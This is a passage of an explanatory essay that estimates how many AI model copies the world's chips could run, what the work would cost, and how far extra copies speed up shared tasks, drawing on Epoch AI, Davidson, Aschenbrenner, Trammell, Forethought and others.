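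The third method counts the tokens a model needs to finish a piece of work. METR, a group that tests AI models, has timed people on software tasks and given the same tasks to models. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight such tasks fill a working day, so one worker corresponds to 800,000 to 8 million tokens a day.

Suppose a company has 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day for running models and gets 19 trillion tokens from them, which is roughly where Epoch AI put OpenAI in 2025. The three definitions give these answers:

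| What counts as one worker | What one worker uses in a day | Workers on this budget |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in a human brain, running all day | 8.6 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations | about 116,000 |
| Speed of human thought, for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | about 80 million |
| Tokens the model needs for eight one-hour tasks | 800,000 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 million to 24 million |

The highest answer is almost 700 times the lowest, mostly because a language model does far less arithmetic than Carlsmith estimates the human brain does. At this company, one token takes about 530 billion operations. A copy that writes at the speed of human thought, between eight and nine tokens a second, therefore uses less than half a percent of Carlsmith's 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The eight-hour day accounts for another factor of three.

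The brain definition suits emulations best, though 10<sup>15</sup> may be much too low for them. Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to do the brain's work, and a program that simulates every synapse could need many times more. The definition is of little use for an AI model, because the amount of arithmetic a model does has no fixed relation to the amount a brain does.

Counting words assumes that a token from the model is worth as much as a token of human thought. Sometimes it is worth more, as when GPT-5 translates a passage with far fewer tokens than a human translator would use thinking about it. On METR's tasks it was worth less, by a factor of about 3 to 33. A firm deciding how many chips to rent is best off counting tokens per task, because this is the only one of the three definitions based on finished work. But the firm has to do the count on its own tasks, and no such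 count exists for a task the model can't do.

The number of tokens per task also changes as developers improve their models. A developer can train a better model or let the existing one think for longer before it answers. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* points out that with longer thinking, each copy needs more compute, so fewer can run at the same time. If a model needs 100 times as many tokens to match a skilled person, the same chips do the work of a hundredth as many people.

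*Before smart AI there will be many mediocre or specialized* expects early AI labour to look like this. It argues that any developer able to train a very large model can also run a huge number of copies. AI could then contribute more to research than people do while each token was still worth less than a second of a researcher's thought. The copies would make up the difference by thinking for a long time, splitting problems into small parts, and generating many solutions but keeping only one. Thousands of mediocre copies might then look to a customer like a single brilliant worker. The author acknowledges assuming that quantity can make up for quality.

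### Estimates made before 2025

Karnofsky used the brain definition in his 2022 Cold Takes blog post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He supposed that the first human-level AI would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years of work, which he described as several hundred million copies running for about a year each. The same compute would run 3.8 billion copies for a month. But if the training had taken 100 days, the cluster could run only about 1.2 billion copies at once.

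Karnofsky took both inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that compared AI with biological brains, but his figure for the computing power needed to run one copy was about a tenth of her central estimate. With her central estimate, the total falls to about 30 million copy-years. He also noted that the owner of such a workforce could use its earnings to rent more hardware, so he treated his number as a starting point.

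In 2023, Davidson applied the idea to GPT-4. OpenAI had not published the training details, so he used an outside estimate that training took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and assumed that it lasted 115 days. The training cluster would then have done about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second. A rule of thumb for training the best model with a fixed amount of compute is to use about 20 tokens of text per parameter. By that rule, GPT-4 would have 500 billion parameters and need 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token to run. The cluster could therefore produce 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each.

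The formula 3*D* gives the same answer more quickly. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, has a training set of 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is therefore enough to generate 30 trillion tokens, or 3 million a second over 115 days. The formula also explains Davidson's forecast of 3 million copies and then 30 million for the next two generations. He assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data of the one before. If the training period stays the same, all of the growth in copies comes from the extra data and none from the extra parameters.

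Davidson was counting streams of text, and GPT-4 could not have done 300,000 jobs. He was more interested in what would happen once a model could. In *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, an episode of the audio edition of the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra and Piper say that a laboratory whose AI could replace all its employees could multiply its workforce by 100,000. A laboratory of 300 people would then have 30 million workers.

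Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher estimate in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected perhaps 100 million human-equivalents, soon running at ten or more times human speed. Much of the increase comes from two assumptions. He took a person's inner monologue to be about 100 tokens a minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate, so the same cluster represents six times as many people. He also expected the cost per token of the leading models to stay roughly flat, because better algorithms would offset the extra arithmetic that bigger models need for each token. He pointed out that GPT-4 cost customers less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release.

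Amodei first wrote of millions of instances in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October of the same year. He repeated the remark in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he tied the number to the clusters he expected by about 2027 and said that each copy could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He added that slow software or the physical world might hold the copies back. The speed estimate comes from a footnote to the first essay, in which he observed that models read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20.

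If a page has 500 words, the model writes 1,500 words a minute. That is 29 times as fast as average typing, which is within Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed, but only about four times as fast as human thought by Epoch AI's figure. Amodei did not publish a calculation for the number of copies. A million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 10 million to 100 million people, which is close to Aschenbrenner's claim.

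*Counting AGIs* collected these estimates and tried five methods of its own. These methods use Epoch AI's projections of future training runs and chip stocks, and two divide the compute of a projected training run by 100 days to find the compute available for running copies. With Davidson's 10 words a second as the yardstick, the results for 2030 range from about 8,000 workers to 6 billion.

The lowest estimate comes from keeping the ratio of training compute to running compute per token at GPT-3's level, about 900 billion to one. Because the ratio is 3*D*, as derived above, this method assumes that a model in 2030 is trained on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was. Developers had already disclosed training sets fifty times as large. The essay calls this approach its least appealing.

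The highest estimate assumes, as Aschenbrenner did, that the cost per token stays flat. It starts from an estimate that OpenAI served 9 million tokens a second in 2024, equivalent to about 675,000 workers, and multiplies that workforce by the growth in the size of training runs. By 2030 a training run is about 9,000 times as large as GPT-4's, and the workforce grows by the same factor. A developer seems unlikely to enlarge its training runs that much without making its models more expensive to run.

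The other two direct methods give surprisingly similar answers. Dividing the projected compute by Carlsmith's brain estimate of 10<sup>15</sup> gives 22 million workers in 2030. The hardware method starts from one H100 chip, which could produce about 256 tokens a second from GPT-4, or a hundredth of that from a model with 100 times the parameters. A company with 102 million such chips could then run just under 20 million workers, or 65 million if future chips make better use of their memory. The agreement is partly luck, because replacing Davidson's yardstick with typing speed raises the hardware answer more than elevenfold without changing the brain answer.

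The fifth method corrects the other four for models that need more tokens than a person does. The essay covers penalties from tenfold to ten-thousandfold. The hardware method, based on human reading speed, gives 49.5 million workers in 2030, but this falls to 49,500 if the model needs a thousand tokens where a person needs one. No other input can change the estimate as much, and nobody had good measurements of this penalty before 2025.

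*Counting AGIs* also lists multipliers that a reader might apply: three for copies that don't sleep, four for several developers reaching the goal together, and two for a developer that stops training. Applying all three multiplies any of its answers by 24.

A commenter on the essay objected to calculating the number of copies from the compute used in one training run. If a company's copies could do any remote job, each rented chip would earn more than it cost, so the company could outbid almost every other cloud customer. It would keep renting until most of the world's chips were running such copies, whoever owned the chips. On this view, the compute from the training run limits the workforce for a few months at most, and the calculation should divide the whole world's compute instead.

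## How many copies could the world's AI chips run now?

In late 2026, Nvidia's newest AI chips could together run roughly 50 million to 2 billion copies of a good open model. The number depends mostly on how much text each copy keeps in memory. Nobody has counted copies directly, so such figures rely on estimates of how many chips exist and how many copies each chip can run.

Epoch AI has published three estimates of how many copies could run. The first, from October 2025, covers only OpenAI. The second, from May 2026, covers Nvidia's newest chips. The third, from October 2026, covers all the high-bandwidth memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027. The estimates use different models and different definitions of a copy, so a larger figure in a later estimate doesn't by itself show growth.

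### OpenAI's chips in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Epoch used press reports to estimate OpenAI's total compute at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and assumed that about 480,000 of them were running models and the rest were used for training and experiments.

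Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways. The first divides the available compute by the 100 billion to 600 billion operations that GPT-5 probably needs for each token, which gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. The second starts from about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, or 16 trillion tokens, and adds a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model, which brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave the 19 trillion used in the previous section's table.

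Epoch AI combined the table's two token-based answers, 80 million workers and 2.4 million to 24 million, to get its median of 7 million. The conversion from tokens to human work is the weakest part of the estimate, since it rests on one measure of thinking speed and one set of software tasks. The token count is also uncertain, because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's size and Epoch AI extrapolated the number of messages from a June figure. But Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion a day, so 19 trillion a day for OpenAI is plausible.

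The 7 million workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, but they could do them at low cost. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, while GPT-5 could do a comparable task for $1 to $10.

OpenAI has more chips now. Epoch AI later used the company's disclosed power capacity to estimate that it had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If OpenAI still used the same share of its chips to run the same model, the estimate of 7 million workers would rise to almost 11 million.

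### Nvidia's newest chips

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much text the world's Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips could generate. There were 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s at the end of 2025, and together they made up about 40% of the world's AI compute. The estimate leaves out Nvidia's older chips and all chips designed by other companies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's chips of all generations provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest.

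Epoch AI assumed that all these chips run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for any one token. It also assumed that every user gets at least 35 tokens a second. Dividing the total output by 35 gives the largest number of copies that could run at that speed:

| Text the model reads before a 1,000-token reply | Total output per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
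|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion tokens | about 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion tokens | about 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million tokens | about 14 million |

The top row is close to an ordinary chat. A typical request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long coding sessions can reach several hundred thousand, so the lower two rows are a better guide to how many agents could run.

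This estimate is better supported than the one for OpenAI because Epoch AI compared its theory with 111 test runs on real hardware. The chips did arithmetic at about 65% of their rated speed and fetched data from memory at about 30% of theirs. Correcting for this and adding a small delay for each token lowered the estimated output of one 72-chip GB200 rack on short requests from 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000.

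The main weakness is that Epoch AI treated every request as a single exchange. In the bottom row, the chips process 128,000 tokens from scratch, generate 1,000, and start again. A working agent takes many steps in the same session, and the chips can store the results of earlier processing instead of repeating it. The 14 million is therefore probably too low for agents running on a model of this size. But the best commercial models may be considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, in which case the chips could run fewer copies.

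### Why memory runs out first

When a copy of a model reads text, the chips process many tokens at once and save intermediate results for each in a key-value cache. This cache covers everything in the copy's context, and the chips must fetch all of it, along with the model's weights, for each new token the copy writes.

All the copies on a rack can share one fetch of the weights. Epoch AI stores Kimi K2.6's trillion weights at half a byte each, so one fetch moves 500 gigabytes, however many copies it serves. But each copy needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the text. The cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, so it takes up about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000.

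Epoch AI's figures are enough for a rough calculation of how many agents with 128,000 tokens of context one rack can run:

1. The rack's memory is rated at 576 terabytes a second. At 30% of that, it delivers about 173.
2. A copy writing 35 tokens a second needs a new token every 29 milliseconds. In that time, the rack can fetch about 4.9 terabytes.
3. The weights take up 0.5 terabytes of this, which leaves 4.4 for the caches.
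4. At 4.5 gigabytes per copy, the rack can serve about 1,000 copies, or 14 per chip.

The arithmetic for those thousand tokens would take well under half of the 29 milliseconds. Doubling the chips' arithmetic speed would therefore not increase the number of copies they could run, but doubling their memory speed would slightly more than double it.

There were about 48,000 of these racks at the end of 2025, so they could have run about 48 million such agents, more than three times the 14 million in the table. The difference comes from letting agents keep their caches between steps. The new estimate is too high in one respect, because it leaves out the new text that an agent has to read as it works, such as web pages and error messages.

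In ordinary chats, more of the model's work is processing new text, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory access. Epoch AI finds that with 8,000 tokens of input, arithmetic becomes the limit once a GB200 rack has about 870 users. Adding users beyond that point only slows everyone down.

Memory also limits how many agents can wait at once. An agent often pauses while a program runs or a person answers a question. During the pause, the operator can keep the agent's cache in memory, where it takes up space that another agent could use, or move it to slower storage. If the operator deletes the cache instead, the chips have to process all the text again when the agent resumes.

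Agents now produce much of the demand for this memory. Downing (2026) reports in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and humans used 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens were text they had already processed.

Developers use spare computing capacity to make up for slow memory. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, which greatly reduces the data it has to fetch but requires roughly four times as much arithmetic in the part of the model that looks back over the text. In another method, speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model then produces several tokens each time it reads from memory, which makes writing up to three times faster. Both methods help only while the chips have computing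 capacity to spare.

Companies that test hardware have changed their methods to reflect the use of coding agents. SemiAnalysis, whose test runs Epoch AI used in May, has since added a test that uses traffic from coding agents, because single requests of 8,000 tokens had become unrealistic. Artificial Analysis, which compares models and hardware, built a benchmark that replays real coding sessions and measures how many agents a system can run at once before they become unacceptably slow.

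Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's results on that benchmark for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model. A GB300 chip ran 57.5 agents at once, and an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, ran 1.4. Nvidia has an incentive to tune its newest system well, so other operators may not reach 57.5. A large model leaves little memory for caches on a small server, which may explain much of the 41-fold gap.

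### All the memory shipped through 2027

Li and Bye explain that the October 2026 estimate starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because memory supply limits chip production. Li calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips those shipments would supply, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

The number of copies depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, estimates that the world's AI chips could run about 30 million to 170 million agents using the leading models. For Claude Fable 5, the range is 30 million to 60 million. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro.

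Nvidia measured 57.5 agents per chip. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million chips. The same chips would run only one to five agents each on the leading models, so firms have a strong reason to send routine work to cheaper models.

The number of agents per chip is also the least certain input for the leading models. Their developers don't publish the details that determine how much memory each copy uses, so outsiders have to guess. The estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro is better founded, because anyone with the hardware can run the model and count how many agents each chip supports.

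The result is an upper limit even if every input is right. It assumes that all the chips run agents, but developers also need chips for training and research. Some chips shipped by the end of 2027 will also not be running by then, because they need a finished data centre with a power supply.

### Turning agents into full-time workers

A week has 168 hours, and a full-time employee works about 40 of them. An agent that never stops therefore works as many hours as 4.2 employees:

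full-time workers, in hours = agents × 168 ÷ 40

Stewart's result for the leading models is roughly 140 million to 720 million full-time workers, which corresponds to 33 million to 171 million agents before rounding. The 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro would work as many hours as 8 billion people. Li and Bye compare these figures with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

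An agent may do more or less work in an hour than a person does. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes 126,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, so an agent using as many would take between 48 minutes and eight hours. If the agents of 2027 were no more efficient, the 140 million to 720 million agents would do as much work per hour as about 18 million to 900 million people. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same task or write them faster, and either change would raise this estimate.

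That conversion also assumes that the agent completes the task. Epoch AI's tests on its own office work showed that it often doesn't, and failures also take up people's time. Suppose an agent makes six attempts an hour at tasks that would each take a person an hour, and each attempt takes a person 15 minutes to check. If half the attempts succeed, the firm gets three hours of work for an hour and a half of checking. If only one in five succeeds, it gets 1.2 hours of work for the same checking, which is less than a person could have done in that time.

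Running an AI agent around the clock helps only when it has work to do at night. An agent that works through a list of software bugs can keep going until morning, but one that answers calls for a dental practice will leave its chips idle for most of the 168 hours in a week unless they can switch to other work.

### How fast the number is growing

The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but this growth has slowed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the new capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the total will eventually grow at that rate too.

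Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute, a standard measure of arithmetic for AI, grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of arithmetic therefore supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

In its May estimate, Epoch AI projected that capacity for a model of fixed size would grow 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the 14 million copies in the bottom row of the table would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026, and the 570 million in the top row to about 1.9 billion, which are the figures given at the start of this section. Both figures cover only the newest Nvidia chips running a model well behind the best, and assume that none of those chips are used for training.

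### What the work costs

More efficient models also let the same chips do more work. Stewart reports that David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI performance. That is a fall of about 47% a quarter, so a task that cost $10 costs about 79 cents a year later. The price of DNA sequencing, which is famous for falling rapidly, fell only a quarter as fast.

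A firm that always wants the newest model may save nothing. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and found three different trends for 2025 and 2026. The price of a given model fell about 10% a year. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, increased token use faster than token prices fell. If the price of a token halves and the new model uses three times as many, the task costs 50% more.

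Zhu's quality-adjusted decline is much slower than the 13-fold a year that Roodman and Emberson found. The studies cover different periods and measure quality in different ways, and the choice of benchmarks alone can change the result substantially. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated rate of decline changed by two thirds of its original size. There is good evidence that last year's level of performance gets cheaper quickly, but much weaker evidence on whether a finished piece of work does. The cost of finished work matters more to a firm deciding how many copies to run.

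The revenue from the projected workforce also depends on prices. Li and Bye assume that AI companies sell, at current prices, a fifth of the compute shipped through 2027 and keep the rest for training, research and other uses. Their main estimate then implies revenue of $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the leading developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, as they have recently, they will reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

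A commenter on their article pointed out that current prices are unlikely to last. If the price of the same work fell 13-fold over a year, the $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion would shrink to about $200 billion to $400 billion. Developers could avoid some of that loss by selling better models at higher prices. They would also need customers for all this work, and Li and Bye don't assume they would find them.

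### A forecast of a million fast copies

The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of how AI might develop over the following few years, projects that a leading AI company will be able to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a human, and together they would use 6% of the company's compute.

A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million people working nonstop, or 210 million full-time workers. That is within Li's range of 140 million to 720 million for all the world's chips, although Li counts hours at ordinary agent speed.

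The total amount of text in the forecast is not extreme. Each copy would think at 500 words, or about 670 tokens, a second, so a million copies would produce 670 million tokens a second. The newest Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could have generated 30 times as much in short chats, but somewhat less than 670 million tokens a second with the longest contexts in Epoch AI's estimate.

The speed of each copy is harder to achieve. In early 2026, Epoch AI found that leading models wrote about 30 to 60 tokens a second for ordinary customers. Buying more of the same chips won't close a gap of more than tenfold, because each copy still has to write its tokens in order. The forecasters therefore rely on specialised chips for running models and on much more efficient algorithms. They also assume that the copies will be superintelligent by then.

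## Does doubling the copies double the work?

Doubling the number of copies doubles the output when each copy can do a separate piece of work that somebody wants. If a phone company has a million customers to answer, it can assign 1,000 customers to each of 1,000 copies. With 2,000 copies, each answers 500 customers and the work takes half the time, because no copy needs to know what the others told their customers.

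Designing the phone is different, because if 2,000 copies each design a whole phone, the company will probably manufacture only one of the designs. To gain more than a wide choice of designs, it has to divide the design work among the copies and combine the results. Trammell explains the difference in terms of rival and non-rival goods. A firm that doubles all its inputs to ordinary production can at least do the same thing twice, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everybody can already use the first team's blueprint.

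Doubling the number of copies on a shared job less than doubles the work done, because some steps have to wait for others, the copies make the same mistakes, and they run short of the other resources the job needs.

### Steps that have to wait

Suppose a job takes one copy 100 hours, and any number of copies can share 95 of them. One copy has to do the other five hours alone, settling the plan at the start and assembling the results at the end. Ten copies finish the job in 14.5 hours, and 1,000 copies finish it in about 5 hours and 6 minutes. Adding more copies can't bring the time below five hours, so the job can never go more than 20 times faster.

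This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel processors in 1967. If *p* is the share of the job that copies can divide and *N* is the number of copies, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

Going from 10 copies to 20 saves four and three quarter hours, but going from 1,000 to 2,000 saves less than three minutes. Using that many copies can also be expensive. If 999 copies sit in memory while one plans and assembles, the firm pays for about 5,100 copy-hours to do a 100-hour job. It can shut the idle copies down, but then it has to reload their context when it needs them.

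The law assumes that the job stays the same size, but a firm with 1,000 copies may want to do a bigger job. It could test the phone's software in 1,000 times as many ways. If that raised the divisible part to 95,000 hours and left the other five hours unchanged, 1,000 copies would take 100 hours, about 950 times faster than one copy. In practice, planning and assembly usually take longer when there are more parts.

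### Errors that copies share

A retailer uses copies of one model to forecast next month's sales, and each copy's forecast is typically off by 10%. If the errors were independent, the average of 100 forecasts would typically be off by only 1%. But the copies had the same training, so they tend to miss in the same direction.

Suppose the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.3, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* forecasts is then worth

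*n* ÷ (1 + 0.3(*n* − 1))

independent ones. That comes to 2.7 for ten copies and approaches 3.3 as the number grows, so the typical error never falls below about 5.5%. The formula is Amdahl's law in another form, with the correlation in place of the share of the job that copies can't divide. The 0.3 is only an example, and a firm would have to measure the correlation on its own tasks.

Adding a different model helps more than adding copies of the same one. If copies of two different models have errors that correlate at only 0.1, the average of many forecasts from each is as accurate as the average of five independent judgements, which no number of copies of one model could match. Trammell considers shared biases a severe limitation of today's models. A hundred Einsteins, he writes, might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects the problem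 to shrink, because neural networks are much easier to alter than brains, and developers could eventually build teams more varied than human ones.

When a firm can easily check an answer, as with a mathematical proof or code that has to pass a test, one correct attempt is enough. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful than when the firm has to average answers, but the copies' shared weaknesses still matter. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 60 problems on any attempt, and no chance of solving another 40. One attempt at each problem solves about 30. Ten attempts at each solve almost all of the 60, but even a million would solve none of the other 40.

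### Missing partners

Copies also depend on other inputs. Suppose each digital lawyer drafts ten contracts a day, and the one human partner who has to approve them can read 40 a day. Four digital lawyers draft as many contracts as the partner can read, so adding a fifth doesn't increase the number of finished contracts. The firm could hire another partner or let copies do some of the checking. How quickly the gains from adding copies shrink depends on how well one input can substitute for another.

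Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) works this out for AI research, where copies could do the thinking but chips have to run the experiments. It uses a standard economic formula for production with two inputs. Let *L* be the amount of research labour and *K* the compute available for experiments, with both equal to 1 today. Then

speed of progress = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

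The parameter *ρ* measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. When *ρ* is 0, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When *ρ* is negative, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of progress, however much labour is added. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> approaches zero and the speed approaches 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. With *ρ* at −0.2, that limit is 2<sup>5</sup>, so an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress only 32-fold.

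Here are all three limits, with the example values used so far:

| Copies, compared with one | Speed-up if 95% of the job divides | Independent judgements if errors correlate at 0.3 | Research speed on fixed compute, *ρ* = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| No limit | 20 | 3.3 | 32 |

The last column is very sensitive to *ρ*. Epoch AI has used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to about −0.4, which puts the ceiling just below 6. At −0.1, the ceiling is 1,024. The weights on labour and compute also matter a good deal here, though Forethought treats them as less important. The formula weights the two equally. With *ρ* kept at −0.2, giving compute a weight of 0.7 lowers the ceiling to about 6, and a weight of 0.3 raises it to more than 400.

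Economists' estimates of *ρ* run from about −1.2 to −0.15, but Forethought argues that AI research is less constrained than these estimates imply. The estimates often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of only about two, whereas automated research would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also reflect the effect of adding workers, while copies might be smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Over longer periods, firms find new methods that suit whatever they have plenty of.

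Forethought argues that researchers need chips only to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. But such experiments have become scarcer over the past decade, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, and Forethought sees no matching slowdown in algorithmic progress.

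It therefore puts *ρ* between −0.2 and 0. The upper bound on the bottleneck's severity rests partly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a ceiling below tenfold is implausible. Forethought cautiously estimates an overall 10–40% chance that AI could multiply effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

### How many researchers can a project absorb?

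Trammell objects that most models of automated research, though they allow for diminishing returns, assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. He gives the example of a factory where robots build robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, then repeat the process.

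He therefore adds another input, which he calls parallelization technology. This is anything that lets people or agents divide research, do it at the same time, and combine the results. Software that coordinates a team of agents would count, as would an accurate simulator of the factory, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once without touching the production line. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or parallelization technology.

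Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 digital researchers and tools that can coordinate 10,000. If the number of researchers grows tenfold each year and the tools' capacity triples, the tools keep up for almost two years. After three years, the laboratory has a million researchers but can make good use of only 270,000.

Trammell uses this to ask whether automated AI research would keep accelerating, with better AI producing more researchers, who then produce better AI. He distinguishes three cases:

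- If parallelization technology improves at least as quickly as effective research inputs grow, the usual prediction of an explosion survives.
- If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes but takes longer to do so.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

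Nobody knows which case applies. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see how many agents can work on a problem before they start to duplicate each other's work, and how much that number rises with better coordination tools.

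He expects copies to be easier to coordinate than people. They can start from the same briefing and use each other's records straight away, and shared aims might help too. Replacing human researchers with copies could therefore bring a large one-time increase in how many can work together, though there would still be a limit.

Programmers are already raising that limit. Kalzumeus Software's *Multiagent coding is the future* (2026) describes a programmer's move from two or three coding agents, about as many as he could sensibly follow in a terminal, to a tool that runs anywhere from two to more than 100. The agents can message each other, and he talks to them through a web page. He discloses that he consults for the tool's builder, a hedge fund with a large stake in Anthropic. His account is evidence that one person can run a hundred agents, but it is harder to establish whether they do fifty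 times the work of two.

Managing agents may not need much human design, either. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) says he was wrong to expect that people would organise agents much as they would build a company, with careful thought about who does what. He now thinks AI can also learn to organise work. If so, parallelization technology could improve with each new model.

### The argument over swarms

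Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that swarms, large groups of agents working on one problem in parallel, save time but do much less to help AI solve harder problems. In the experiments he reviews, the gains from adding agents often shrink very quickly and may stop. At 100 agents, the gains are already far below what forecasts of runaway AI progress assume, and when he extrapolates to a billion agents, the gap grows to orders of magnitude.

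He also cites OpenAI's own researchers, who used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That is about 7% more experiments for each doubling of tokens. This fits the idea that other necessary inputs are missing, since experiments need chips as well as tokens. The other tokens weren't necessarily wasted, because agents may have used them to plan better experiments or do other work.

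Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and extending any curve from 100 agents to a billion is very speculative. There is also at least one striking case on the other side. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, notes that many people credit a large swarm with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But one success isn't enough to tell how much the swarm contributed and how much the underlying model did.

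The best reply to Naam comes from the philosopher Toby Ord. *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026), an issue of the newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes his analysis. Ord treats a swarm of agents as another way of using more tokens on a problem. In one comparison, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four therefore used about half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory they could finish in about half the time.

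More generally, Ord finds that using ten times as many agents has the same effect as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. By the same rule, doubling the agents has the same effect as giving one agent 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens. This is well short of double, but Ord thinks it is enough that swarms could make an intelligence explosion more likely, and he had hoped for a lower figure. Speed is valuable in research because each result can inform the next experiment sooner.

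Naam and Ord may both be right, since they measure different things. Naam asks whether more agents can solve problems that fewer agents can't. Ord asks how many tokens a single agent would need to match a swarm. If a problem is so hard that extra tokens no longer help, extra agents won't help much either. Ord's rule also has no ceiling, an assumption Trammell objects to, so it is a better guide to a swarm of ten than a swarm of a million.

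### What happened inside companies

The most detailed study of a workforce full of copies comes from Anthropic, which sells them. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) combined employment records, AI usage logs, output figures, calendars and a staff survey with 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents working directly with employees put in six hours for every hour employees worked.

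The ratio depends on what counts as an agent's hour. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that the researchers counted the time agents and their subagents spent generating text and using tools, but left out waits of more than 30 minutes. They assumed each employee works 40 hours a week. In the research organisation, the ratio was 19 to 1. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report, adds that the six-to-one figure leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. With those included, agents had already overtaken employees in March.

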